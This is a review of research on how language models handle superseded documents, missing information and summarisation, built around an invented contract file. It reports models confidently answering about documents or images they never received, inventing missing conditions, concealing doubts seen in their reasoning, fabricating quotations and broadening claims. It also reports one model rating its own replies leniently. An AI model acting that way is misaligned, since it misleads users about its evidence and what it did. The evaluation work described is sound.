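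DRQA is also an imperfect test of supersession. Li and colleagues intended the document date to be the only sign that a figure is old, but their instructions for generating the older documents require the text to give a different time period, such as the first quarter of 2023. A figure for that quarter doesn't replace the figure for the second quarter of 2024, and a careful reader could choose between them from the question alone.

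The paper's main proposal is a change to how the model picks each token. For every document, the method first asks the model whether the document contains enough information to answer the question, and takes the probability of "yes" as a score. At each token it adds a second score for how strongly the model favours particular next tokens when it has only that document. It then adjusts the token scores that the model produces from all the documents together:

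adjusted scores = scores from all documents + margin × (scores from best document − scores from worst document)

The margin is the difference between the two documents' combined scores. The adjustment raised accuracy with five documents by 3.7 to 5.3 percentage points. With the second score alone, the smallest model did slightly worse than with no adjustment (about 10.4% against 11.4%), which suggests that a misleading document can produce a very confident next token. Neither score includes a rule about dates. The 2023 contract has enough information to answer the question about notice, so there is no clear reason why the method would favor the amendment.

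### Medical research rarely replaces itself cleanly

A contract amendment formally replaces earlier text, but a new medical study usually adds to older ones and may or may not overturn them. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects answers about medicines. They took 1,476 medicines from Australia's regulator and asked six standard questions about each, such as how to use it and what its side effects are. For evidence, they searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, and found abstracts for 1,074 of the medicines.

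Javadi and colleagues had five models answer questions using up to five abstracts per question. They selected the abstracts in three ways: those that best matched the question, those that contradicted the other abstracts most, and those that contradicted them least. A separate program estimated the contradictions by comparing similar sentences. The researchers then used ROUGE-1 to measure how many words each answer shared with the regulator's official leaflet.

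They report that this score fell by an average of 18.2% when the models got the most contradictory abstracts instead of the best-matching ones, but the values in their table show a fall of about 13%, from 0.131 to 0.114. Even that overstates the effect of contradiction, because the score was only 0.118 with the least contradictory abstracts. Between the least and most contradictory abstracts, it fell by only about 3.5%.

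Word overlap is also a weak test of medical accuracy. An answer with the wrong dose can share nearly all its words with the leaflet, and a correct answer in different words can score badly.

The study is even less informative about outdated evidence, because none of its three conditions isolates the age of the abstracts. The ranking for the best-matching abstracts also gave extra weight to recent publication, so relevance, age and contradiction all varied together. Discarding old research could still leave plenty of disagreement, since high contradiction scores were more common among abstracts from 2010 onwards than among those from before 2000.

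### Four hundred updates to the same value

In most of these tests, both the search and the model can fail. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) removed the search and put every update into the context in order. The model reads a long stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock", and has to report the last value for each label. The test used 46 labels, each with 3 to 400 values, and randomly mixed the updates to different labels.

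Each time the number of updates doubled, a model's accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same label. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates per label, all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero, while the large ones still did fairly well. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the length of the text constant, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

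Telling the models to forget earlier values, or marking most of them as outdated, helped very little. If that also applies to documents, it is safer to keep superseded text out of the context than to include it with a warning, at least when the question is only about the current position.

A contract with one amendment has far fewer than 400 updates, and the better models had no trouble with small numbers of updates. The experiment is more relevant to something like a patient's chart, where the same few measurements recur hundreds of times. The models it tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

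A follow-up, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), tested whether earlier values interfere more with recall of later ones, or the reverse. Interference from earlier values was stronger in all 39 models tested, whereas studies of human memory typically find the opposite. Fewer than 1% of the errors were made-up values. So when a model gets a current value wrong in this kind of test, some passage in the text very likely supports its answer.

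### What a version label leaves open

In addition to a version number, Xu proposes storing the start and end dates of each passage's validity, a trust score based on its source, and links to any passage that it replaces or that replaces it. The search combines this information with the passage's similarity to the question. On a synthetic test with 258 passages and 138 questions, the share of outdated answers fell from 35.0% to 13.3%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small test by the system's designer, and the contract file shows several problems that such labels don't solve.

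A record's date may not show whether its terms are current. The two emails are newer than the amendment, so a rule that prefers the newest record would select them and return the old figure of 30 days. An undated copy of the contract is also hard to place in order, and if someone scans the 2023 contract in 2025, the file may carry the later date. VersionRAG looks for a version label in a document's first pages, and Huwiler and colleagues warn that it may fail when the label appears only in the file name or is written as a date.

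Age is also a poor guide to validity. In Xu's formula, the time score of a valid passage halves every 30 days by default, while a passage outside its validity period gets a fixed 0.05. As printed, the formula gives a valid clause a lower time score than an expired one once the valid clause is about 130 days old. Users can change the 30-day setting, but any such decay is the wrong model for a contract clause, which doesn't become less binding each month.

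Signatures are a separate problem, because a date does not show whether a change took effect. Xu's system marks an old passage as replaced when a new one arrives with the same document identifier and position. If an employee uploads an unsigned draft of the revised contract under the old identifier, the system will mark the signed clause as replaced. A later check for contradictions weighs how recent each passage is, the authority of its source and feedback from users, but none of these shows whether the parties signed.

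Some documents replace only part of an earlier one. The amendment changes the notice period but presumably leaves the prices, delivery terms and liability clauses of the 2023 contract in force. A system that keeps only the latest document would lose those terms. To keep them, a system needs to record which clauses have been replaced, and by what. Huwiler and colleagues list the amendment structures of legal documents among the things they have not tested.

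In González and Díaz's audit method, a language model breaks each document into three-part facts, such as "supply contract, notice period, 30 days", and links each fact to its source. If two documents give different values for the same item, the system reports both. In four of their test cases, the answer was correct but the retrieved passages also contained a contradictory value, such as 28 January instead of 21 January 1793 for the execution of Louis XVI. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed these contradictions.

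The method has clear limits. It found 34 of 40 facts chosen as a test, and the contradictions were planted errors, not real versions. González and Díaz work for Mentomy, the company whose platform they used. The facts have no date field, so the method would flag a properly signed amendment as conflicting with the clause it replaced. For the contract file, though, a report showing both clauses and their sources would be more useful than a rule that picks one, because it would prompt someone to look for the missing signature page.

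## Missing information: how a model fills a gap

The contract file is missing the amendment's signature page. A careful colleague would point this out or ask for the page. When a model declines to answer or says that the records don't settle the question, researchers call this abstention. If the model gives a number of days instead, it has filled the gap with an assumption that the reader can't see.

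### Filling a blank once or many times

Statisticians have the same problem when people skip survey questions. One remedy, called imputation, is to fill each blank with a likely value. In van Buuren's example, if an analyst replaces each missing body mass index with an average for similar people, the completed data will contain too few obese people, because averages are rarely extreme. The invented values also look just like the real ones.

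Multiple imputation is one way to avoid this. The analyst fills in the blanks several times with different plausible values, repeats the analysis on each completed copy, and looks at how much the results vary. The results should vary more when more data is missing.

In his 2026 paper, van Buuren proposes holding language models to the same standard. When part of a text is missing, each answer implicitly fills it in, so asking the same question repeatedly is like making several imputations. If the model handles the gap properly, its answers should vary more as more text is missing. This is an analogy, and he doesn't show that models reconstruct the missing text internally, but researchers can test models against the standard without knowing whether they do.

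### Agreement and entropy

Let p_k be the share of repeated answers that give answer k. Sampling agreement (c) is the largest of these shares, while response entropy (H) uses all of them:

c = max_k p_k

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

With natural logarithms, ten answers give these values:

| Ten answers to the same question | c | H |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seven "30 days", three "60 days" | 0.7 | 0.61 |
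| Five "30 days", five "60 days" | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Five alike, the other five all different | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| All different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

If ten answers split evenly between two values, c is 0.5 and H is 0.69. If five answers agree and the other five each give a different value, c is still 0.5 but H rises to 1.50, because entropy also depends on how scattered the less common answers are. Such scatter is expected when a model is guessing.

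In van Buuren's version, two answers count as the same only if their wording matches after some tidying up, so paraphrases raise the entropy. Other methods avoid this by grouping answers by meaning.

### What happened when the text was cut

The experiment used 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a public set of questions whose answers are short phrases in an accompanying text. For each paragraph, van Buuren asked GPT-4o mini one question ten times, with an answer of one to three words. He did this with the whole paragraph, with only the first 50%, 30% or 10%, and with no paragraph.

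The measures differed most clearly on 148 questions for which the model needed the paragraph. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.05 but sampling agreement was still 0.52. On average, about half of the ten answers agreed with each other, and they were nearly always wrong. Entropy rose as the text was removed, but this is partly because van Buuren chose these questions for their high entropy without the paragraph and low entropy with it.

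The full sample is a fairer test. With half of each paragraph removed, entropy explained 24.3% of the variation in accuracy and agreement explained 18.6%. Entropy is the better signal, but neither is much help in judging whether a particular answer is right.

What the model did without any text helps explain why. In each of the three named groups below, the model answered correctly when it had the whole paragraph.

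| Group | Answers without the paragraph | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The same correct answer each time | 54 |
| Biased | The same wrong answer each time | 41 |
| Uncertain | Different answers | 175 |
| Other | No clear pattern of these kinds | 130 |

The model had memorised that the Denver Broncos represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50, and could give that answer with or without the paragraph. It was uncertain about the theme of that Super Bowl. The answer in the paragraph is "golden anniversary", but without the paragraph the model invented answers such as "Legacy Game" and "Celebration of Champions". The question about what AFC stands for, described earlier, is in the biased group.

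Neither measure can detect biased answers. Ten identical wrong answers have c = 1 and H = 0, just like ten identical right ones, so no calculation based on the spread of the answers can separate them. With no text to go on, the model gave the same answer every time to each of the 95 questions in the memorised and biased groups, and it got 41 of them (about 43%) wrong.

van Buuren suspects that softmax is partly to blame, because it concentrates probability on the most likely answer even when the input says little. This doesn't seem like the whole explanation. Softmax gives equal scores equal probabilities, and the 175 uncertain questions went through the same function and produced varied answers. It seems more likely that training left the model with a strong association between "AFC" and football in Asia, which the missing paragraph would have overridden.

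All of these numbers come from one small model released in 2024. SQuAD dates from 2016 and is well known, so the model may have learned some answers in training, which would inflate the memorised group. The three-word limit also leaves the model little room to say that part of the text is missing. A newer model allowed to give longer answers might do better, though the experiment can't show how much.

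In a proper set of imputations for the contract, the parties would have signed in some runs and not in others, so the answers would be a mixture of 60 and 30. The mixture would show that something is unsettled, but its proportions would at best reflect how often companies sign such amendments, which is not evidence about this one. In practice, the two emails may push every run towards 30, giving a biased answer with no spread. Ten replies that all give the correct answer, "30 or 60 days, depending on the signature", would also have c = 1 and H = 0, so low entropy doesn't show whether the model took the gap into account.

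The same problem affects a third measure in the paper, the resolution ratio, which compares the entropy without any text (H_0) to the entropy with it:

ρ = (H_0 − H) / H_0

A ratio of 1 means that the text removed all the variation in the model's answers. Whole paragraphs removed about 80% of it on average. If a model gives ten varying answers without the contract file and answers "30 days" all ten times with it, the ratio is 1, even if 30 days is wrong.

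### No right option on the list

Another way to create a gap is to remove the correct answer from a multiple-choice question. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, did this with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked each model for an answer and a confidence score. They counted a wrong answer as unsafe if its stated confidence was above 0.8.

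| Model | Abstained | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because its average confidence was only 0.69. Someone who filters answers by stated confidence would be better off with GPT-5, and someone who waits for the model to decline would be better off with GPT-4o. (The Llama row is only approximate. The published rate for all its wrong answers is 79.8%, which is lower than the rate for confident ones and so can't be right.)

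Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe the design as a test of missing clinical information, but the questions stayed intact. If a question contains everything needed to identify a drug and that drug isn't on the list, it is false to answer that there is insufficient information, so a model that works out the correct drug has no accurate option to choose. This may partly explain the low abstention rates, which are weak evidence of how the same models would treat a file with a page missing.

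*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested newer models with more accurate wording. Afrasyab replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models that such an option might be the right choice. In a separate test, he removed the description of the patient, leaving only the final question and the options, and added an option saying that there was not enough information. The table shows how often each model failed to abstain. The last column comes from a third test, on ordinary conversations.

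| Model | Right option removed, US exam | Right option removed, Indian exam | Patient description removed, US exam | Half of a message removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.7% | 37.5% | 22.3% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 40.5% | 17.7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.3% | 30.5% | 8.7% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.7% | 25.0% | 12.7% | 33% |

These models did much better than the older ones, even on questions from the same Indian exam. But the models, the instructions and the replacement option all changed between the two studies, so it isn't clear which change caused the improvement. The rates also vary a lot with the set of questions. When Afrasyab removed the text before the question in the Indian exam, all four models gave an ordinary answer more than 85% of the time. He attributes this to the questions being short enough to answer without that text.

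Warning a model that wrong answers lose points doesn't solve the problem either. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), models were told that there might be no valid option and that a wrong choice would be penalized, but they still chose an invalid option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time. They did so even on questions they had reliably answered correctly when the right option was available. Finding the right answer and rejecting a list that lacks it seem to be partly separate skills.

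This matters for software that sorts contracts into fixed categories. A form that offers only "30 days", "60 days" and "90 days" has no correct option for the invented file, so it in effect recreates the conditions of the experiment.

### Half a message

For the test in the last column, Afrasyab took 50 health conversations and deleted the second half of the user's final message. A good reply would point out that something was missing, express doubt or ask a question. In one case, the message included cholesterol results and broke off at "I'd like". Grok 4.3 interpreted the results and made a recommendation, though it never received the user's question. In another case, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that the question seemed to have been cut off, then guessed the rest and answered the question it had guessed.

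The models' ranking in conversation is almost the reverse of their ranking on the multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest or second-highest failure rate on each exam test in the table but by far the lowest in conversation, while Gemini 3.5 Flash went from one of the best to the worst. With 50 conversations, the exact order of the models in between is uncertain. Still, a good result on a test with an explicit "not enough information" option doesn't guarantee that a model will do well without that option.

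The conversation results also depend on who does the grading. For the figures in the table, language models graded the replies, and none graded a model made by its own company. When GPT-5.5 graded its own replies, its failure rate was 14% instead of 30%. Afrasyab also asked two independent clinicians to grade 50 of the replies. One accepted 52% and the other 70%, while the four model judges accepted between 66% and 84%. The true failure rates may be higher than those in the table, although the clinicians' disagreement shows that there is no single standard for an appropriate reply.

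Many of the gaps were also unlike those in real records. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that 14 were still answerable and 24 stopped in the middle of a word, which makes the gap obvious. But a contract amendment can read fluently even without its signature page, and Afrasyab expects this kind of incomplete text to be the hardest case.

### Too little text from a search

In a RAG system, the collection may contain information that the search results lack. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that helps separate failures of the search from failures of the model. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information it contains. It is insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

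The definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a deployed system can apply it. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply it to 115 questions and contexts that people had already labelled, and its judgement was right 93% of the time.

The definition gives the right result for the whole contract file: the context is insufficient because the file contains two notice periods and nothing that decides between them. But suppose the search returns only the 2023 contract and the two emails. Then "30 days" is a plausible answer, nothing in those records mentions an amendment, and the context counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow a context to count as sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong. A check based on this definition can detect a gap that is visible in the retrieved text, but not a missing record that no retrieved record mentions.

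They also found that retrieved text made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is expected, since the retrieved text often contains the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several steps.

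Blocking every answer for which the context is insufficient would also block many correct ones. The leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and on others the model could supply the missing fact from its training. Neither is a good reason to trust an answer about a private contract. A model's training data is unlikely to show whether these two companies signed, and even a correct guess about notice would have no evidence behind it. These results are from 2024 models, and Joren and colleagues did not test private records.

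### Does reasoning help?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason in writing before they answer often made them less likely to recognise that something is missing, even though reasoning gives them more opportunity to do so. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. For some mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted everything before the final sentence, leaving the question without the numbers or facts it depended on.

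To isolate the effect of reasoning, one study compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained, although s1.1 was more accurate on questions that did have answers. The reasoning versions often made up the missing condition and then solved the resulting problem correctly.

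The written reasoning frequently contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal activity showed whether a problem was solvable even when the models failed to abstain. The failure may therefore lie at least partly in the step from reasoning to answer, and a reader who sees only the answer does not see these doubts.

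Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards definite, checkable answers is responsible, because it gives a model little reason to abstain. They found some support for this in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, though for questions with missing context, an earlier stage had already reduced it sharply.

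The 24% figure shouldn't be applied to all reasoning models, because it comes from two open models of early 2025. When the researchers varied how much OpenAI's o1 reasoned, the results were mixed. They also used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right 88% of the time. The four models in Afrasyab's 2026 tests all reasoned before answering, and in the US exam tests they usually chose the abstention option. He did not run them without reasoning, so his results can't show whether reasoning helped.

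For most users, changing the prompt is more practical. When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing when a model should not give a definite answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with no significant increase in unnecessary abstentions. For the contract, a user might tell the model to count an amendment only if the file shows that both parties signed it, and to name any missing page. The user still has to know what a complete file would contain.

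### Files that never arrive

In the most extreme case, the model receives none of the material the user is asking about. An upload can fail, a link can lead to a login page, or a scanned document can store its text as an image that the software doesn't read. The user sees an attachment, while the model's context contains only the question and perhaps a file name.

OpenAI tested a version of this by removing images from prompts and asking about them. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to Claude and published by Hetzscholdt, reports that OpenAI's o3 gave confident answers about the absent images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These figures are second-hand and call for some caution. OpenAI also describes GPT-5 as a system that sends some questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, so the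 9% rate may not apply to both models.

In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later reasoning model, OpenAI describes rerunning the deception tests from the GPT-5 card and adding two new ones. One of the new tests covers requests for unnecessary confirmation. A model can also ask for too much. If a system requested the signature page every time someone asked about the 2023 delivery terms, it would be a nuisance, and people would soon ignore it.

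A missing image is an unusually clear gap because the question refers to something that isn't there. A model may miss a signature page that a person reading the paper file would see. Signature pages are often scans, and if the software extracts only typed text, the page can be in the company's folder but not in the text the model reads. The reply "the file contains no signature page" would then accurately describe the model's context but not the folder.

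The essay recommends that systems report what they have read. For the amendment, a user who saw even a plain entry such as "pages 1 to 3 read, page 4 contains no text" would know to open page 4.

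## Summaries: how attribution, doubt and exceptions are lost

When a manager asks a model to summarise the whole contract file instead of asking about the notice period, the model has no question to indicate which facts matter. A useful summary has to leave out most of the file, so an omission is an error only if the reader needed the information. The summary can leave out the invoice, for example, but it must say that the signature page is missing.

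### Selecting, merging and shortening

Summarising involves selecting what to keep, merging what several records have in common, and putting the result into fewer words. A model doesn't do these as separate steps, since it writes a summary one token at a time like any other answer, but each can introduce its own kind of error. These examples are invented:

| Operation | In the file | In the summary | What the reader loses |
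|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | An amendment with a 60-day notice period and no signature page | Nothing | The possibility that the period is 60 days |
| Merging | A 2024 amendment, and two later emails that quote 30 days | "The parties amended the contract in 2024 and later confirmed a notice period of 30 days." | The disagreement between the amendment and the emails |
| Shortening | An email in which the writer quotes 30 days | "The notice period is 30 days." | The speaker |
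| Shortening | An amendment that sets 60 days if both parties signed it | "The notice period is 60 days." | The condition |

The merged sentence is probably the hardest to catch. The file contains a 2024 amendment and later emails that quote 30 days, so a reader who looks up either half will find it. But no record shows that the parties confirmed 30 days after amending the contract, so that claim is a hallucination.

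The other three errors involve no invention. When records contradict each other, repetition and position can influence which statement a model selects, as in the earlier experiments. Merging and shortening the records can then remove any sign that they disagreed.

### Opinions that become facts

Journalists need to know who made each claim, so their work is a good test of whether models preserve attribution. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They put five questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that searches a user's documents and cites passages from them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to specific testimony with page numbers.

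Each tool answered all five questions with 10 documents and again with 100. Gemini and NotebookLM also answered them with all 300, which was more than ChatGPT accepted. Of the resulting 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination: 4 of 10 from ChatGPT, 6 of 15 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM. (The paper gives the ChatGPT and Gemini counts the wrong way round, but both come to 40%. The corrected counts imply 36 hallucinations in all, which fits the paper's statement that the five most serious made up 14%.)

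Most of the tools' errors were interpretations that the documents didn't support, such as describing an article as written for a general audience or a court filing as intended for legal practitioners. The tools also left out who had said something, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. They turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and a news source's concerns into the tool's own assertions. Hedges such as "is seen as" didn't solve the problem, because they don't identify who holds the view.

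Several of the hallucinations that Hagar and colleagues found contained fabricated quotations, so their conclusion that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations" goes too far. In another case, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as a response to Chinese policy, a claim that was not in the document it cited.

One question required a comparison of the Supreme Court's TikTok ruling and a Washington Post article. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on this question at every collection size, which accounts for five of their ten faulty responses. Combining two specific sources may be harder than describing a general theme, but the sample is too small to be sure.

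The same caution applies to NotebookLM's lower error rate. Hagar and colleagues think its citations help, and advise newsrooms that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. They may be right, but the difference between 2 errors in 15 responses and 10 in 25 could also be due to chance. All the documents were about one topic, and one author labelled every response, with no one else checking the labels. Hagar and colleagues describe the results as directional.

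The 30% figure also doesn't count omissions. A response that left out the strongest argument against a ban but described everything else accurately would have counted as free of hallucinations.

### Conclusions that become broader

A summary can keep a claim but drop the limits on it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

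- It described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It gave a result in the present tense, as though it held generally.
- It recommended an action.

In one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide an effective and safe treatment option for this group. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added "safe", which is not in the abstract's conclusion.

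Some abstracts already have broad conclusions, so Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted these from the total for each model:

excess = summaries with a broad conclusion − abstracts with a broad conclusion

A broad conclusion appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, an excess of 45. The table gives the excess for all ten models, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test that model with that prompt on these abstracts.

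| Model | Group | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | Older | 31 | – |
| Claude 2 | Older | −1 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | 21 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Newer | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 20 | – |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 26 | 67 |

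Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The two Llama models are the best evidence for this, because they are the same size and ran at the same temperature, and the excess more than doubled from the older model to the newer one. The other comparisons are weaker evidence because the researchers used most of the newer models through their websites, where the temperature is unknown, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. One newer model, ChatGPT-4.5, did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models in March 2025, so the study can't show whether the trend has continued since then.

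The instruction to avoid inaccuracies had the opposite of its intended effect in every model that received it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they did not test this explanation. They tried only one such instruction, and a more specific one, such as "keep the doses, dates and conditions", might work better.

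The measure is strict, so the percentages include changes that would mislead few readers. For example, one abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary used "is associated", which counted as an overgeneralisation even though the summary still named the group.

With contracts, though, a change of tense can make a true statement false. If the parties signed the amendment, "The 2023 contract set a notice period of 30 days" is still true, but "The notice period is 30 days" is false.

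Shortening a text doesn't have to make its claims broader. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for other doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the summaries by the models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as in those by the experts. This doesn't show that models are worse than human writers in general, because other writers, such as those in press offices, may well be less careful than Journal Watch.

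### Errors in medical summaries

Some hospitals now use language models to draft discharge summaries, which staff write so that the next doctor knows what happened during a patient's stay. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week pilot, begun in August 2025, in which 11 physicians on a 24-bed Stanford Health Care unit received a draft for each of their patients every morning. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the error rates were 25% for missing information, 20% for factual mistakes and 2% for made-up content.

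A discharge summary can hide a doctor's doubt by leaving information out. Suppose a hospital doctor thinks a patient probably has pneumonia but hasn't ruled out heart failure. If the summary lists only pneumonia, it is accurate about the leading diagnosis, but the next doctor may have no reason to check the patient's heart.

According to epocrates, many of the items missing from the Stanford pilot's summaries were events that happened after the system had produced its overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes. A better model couldn't have included these, because it wouldn't have received them either. Others were details that the model had not treated as important, and a better model might include more of them. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected doctors' feedback on 208 summaries from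 a different tool, and the problems it reported included omissions caused by limits on how much text that tool could process.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied notes that models write from medical consultations. Most of the researchers work at Tortus AI, a London company, and were testing its own system. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 18 configurations. Asgari and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% across all 18. Changes to the prompts and workflow brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had found in notes written by people.

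Even when hallucinations are rare, some can be serious. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which discusses these results, notes that 44% of the hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That would be roughly 84 of about 191 faulty sentences. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, used the same standard of severity and classed 10 of 19 hallucinations as major.

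### A tool that used 5.8% of the notes

In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues released a preprint about Epic IP Insights, a summarising tool built into the electronic records of a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's blog post *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives their main results. The study covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters, and the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

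The "twelve percent" in the headline is the share of facts, not summaries, that an automated detector flagged as hallucinated. Bodanki and colleagues built the detector, which split each summary into pieces of roughly one fact each. Across 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 pieces, which is about 4,770 in total, or seven per summary.

Yesil Science takes the 11.79% rate to mean that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts, but that rate depends on the detector's accuracy. The detector agreed with doctors' judgements on 96.95% of 295 pieces. If it is equally accurate elsewhere, the true rate should be within about three percentage points of 11.79%. But those 295 pieces came from only five summaries, too few to represent all the patients and types of note in seven hospitals.

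The 5.8% figure doesn't by itself show how much the summaries missed. Hospital notes can repeat each other, and a good summary might need only the most recent ones. But an allergy or an abandoned diagnosis may appear in a single old note. If the tool doesn't use that note, the fact is lost before the model starts writing, just as when a search fails to find the amendment.

Running the tool again often changed the summary. Of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning. The differences weren't necessarily errors, because both summaries in a pair could be accurate but include different facts. Still, what a doctor learns about a patient may depend on which version they read.

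### Comparisons with human writers

People also leave things out when they summarise. An omission rate of 25% would look much less alarming if doctors missed just as much, but studies comparing models with doctors have conflicting results about which does better.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Reviewers rated most pairs as equivalent. The doctors' summaries were slightly more complete and the model's slightly more concise, with no significant difference in correctness. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

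UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* describes a Stony Brook University study of 60 hospital stays of 7 to 21 days. Reviewers found fewer missing details in the model's summaries than in those written by people. Long stays produce a lot of notes, which may favour a system that can process them quickly. Clinicians had also helped design the system around what doctors need after a patient goes home.

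In a pilot with 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, doctors in training edited a smaller share of the drafts written by a model than of those written by people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. But the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as model drafts. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of quality, because people may leave a mistake in place when the text around it reads well.

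These studies used different systems, patients and standards, so they don't show whether models or doctors generally write better summaries. The Stony Brook result suggests, though, that using a model doesn't inevitably lead to omissions.

### One error rate can sound like another

Hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6% in the studies cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such research. Some of that range must reflect real differences between models and tasks, but studies also count different things:

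| Study | What the percentage counts | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hagar and colleagues | Responses with at least one hallucination | 30% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucinations among sentences in clinical notes | 1.47% |
| Bodanki and colleagues, in Yesil Science | Small pieces of content flagged by a detector | 11.79% |

A low rate per sentence can mean a high rate per document. If each sentence has a probability r of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, the probability that a note of n sentences contains at least one is:

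P = 1 − (1 − r)^n

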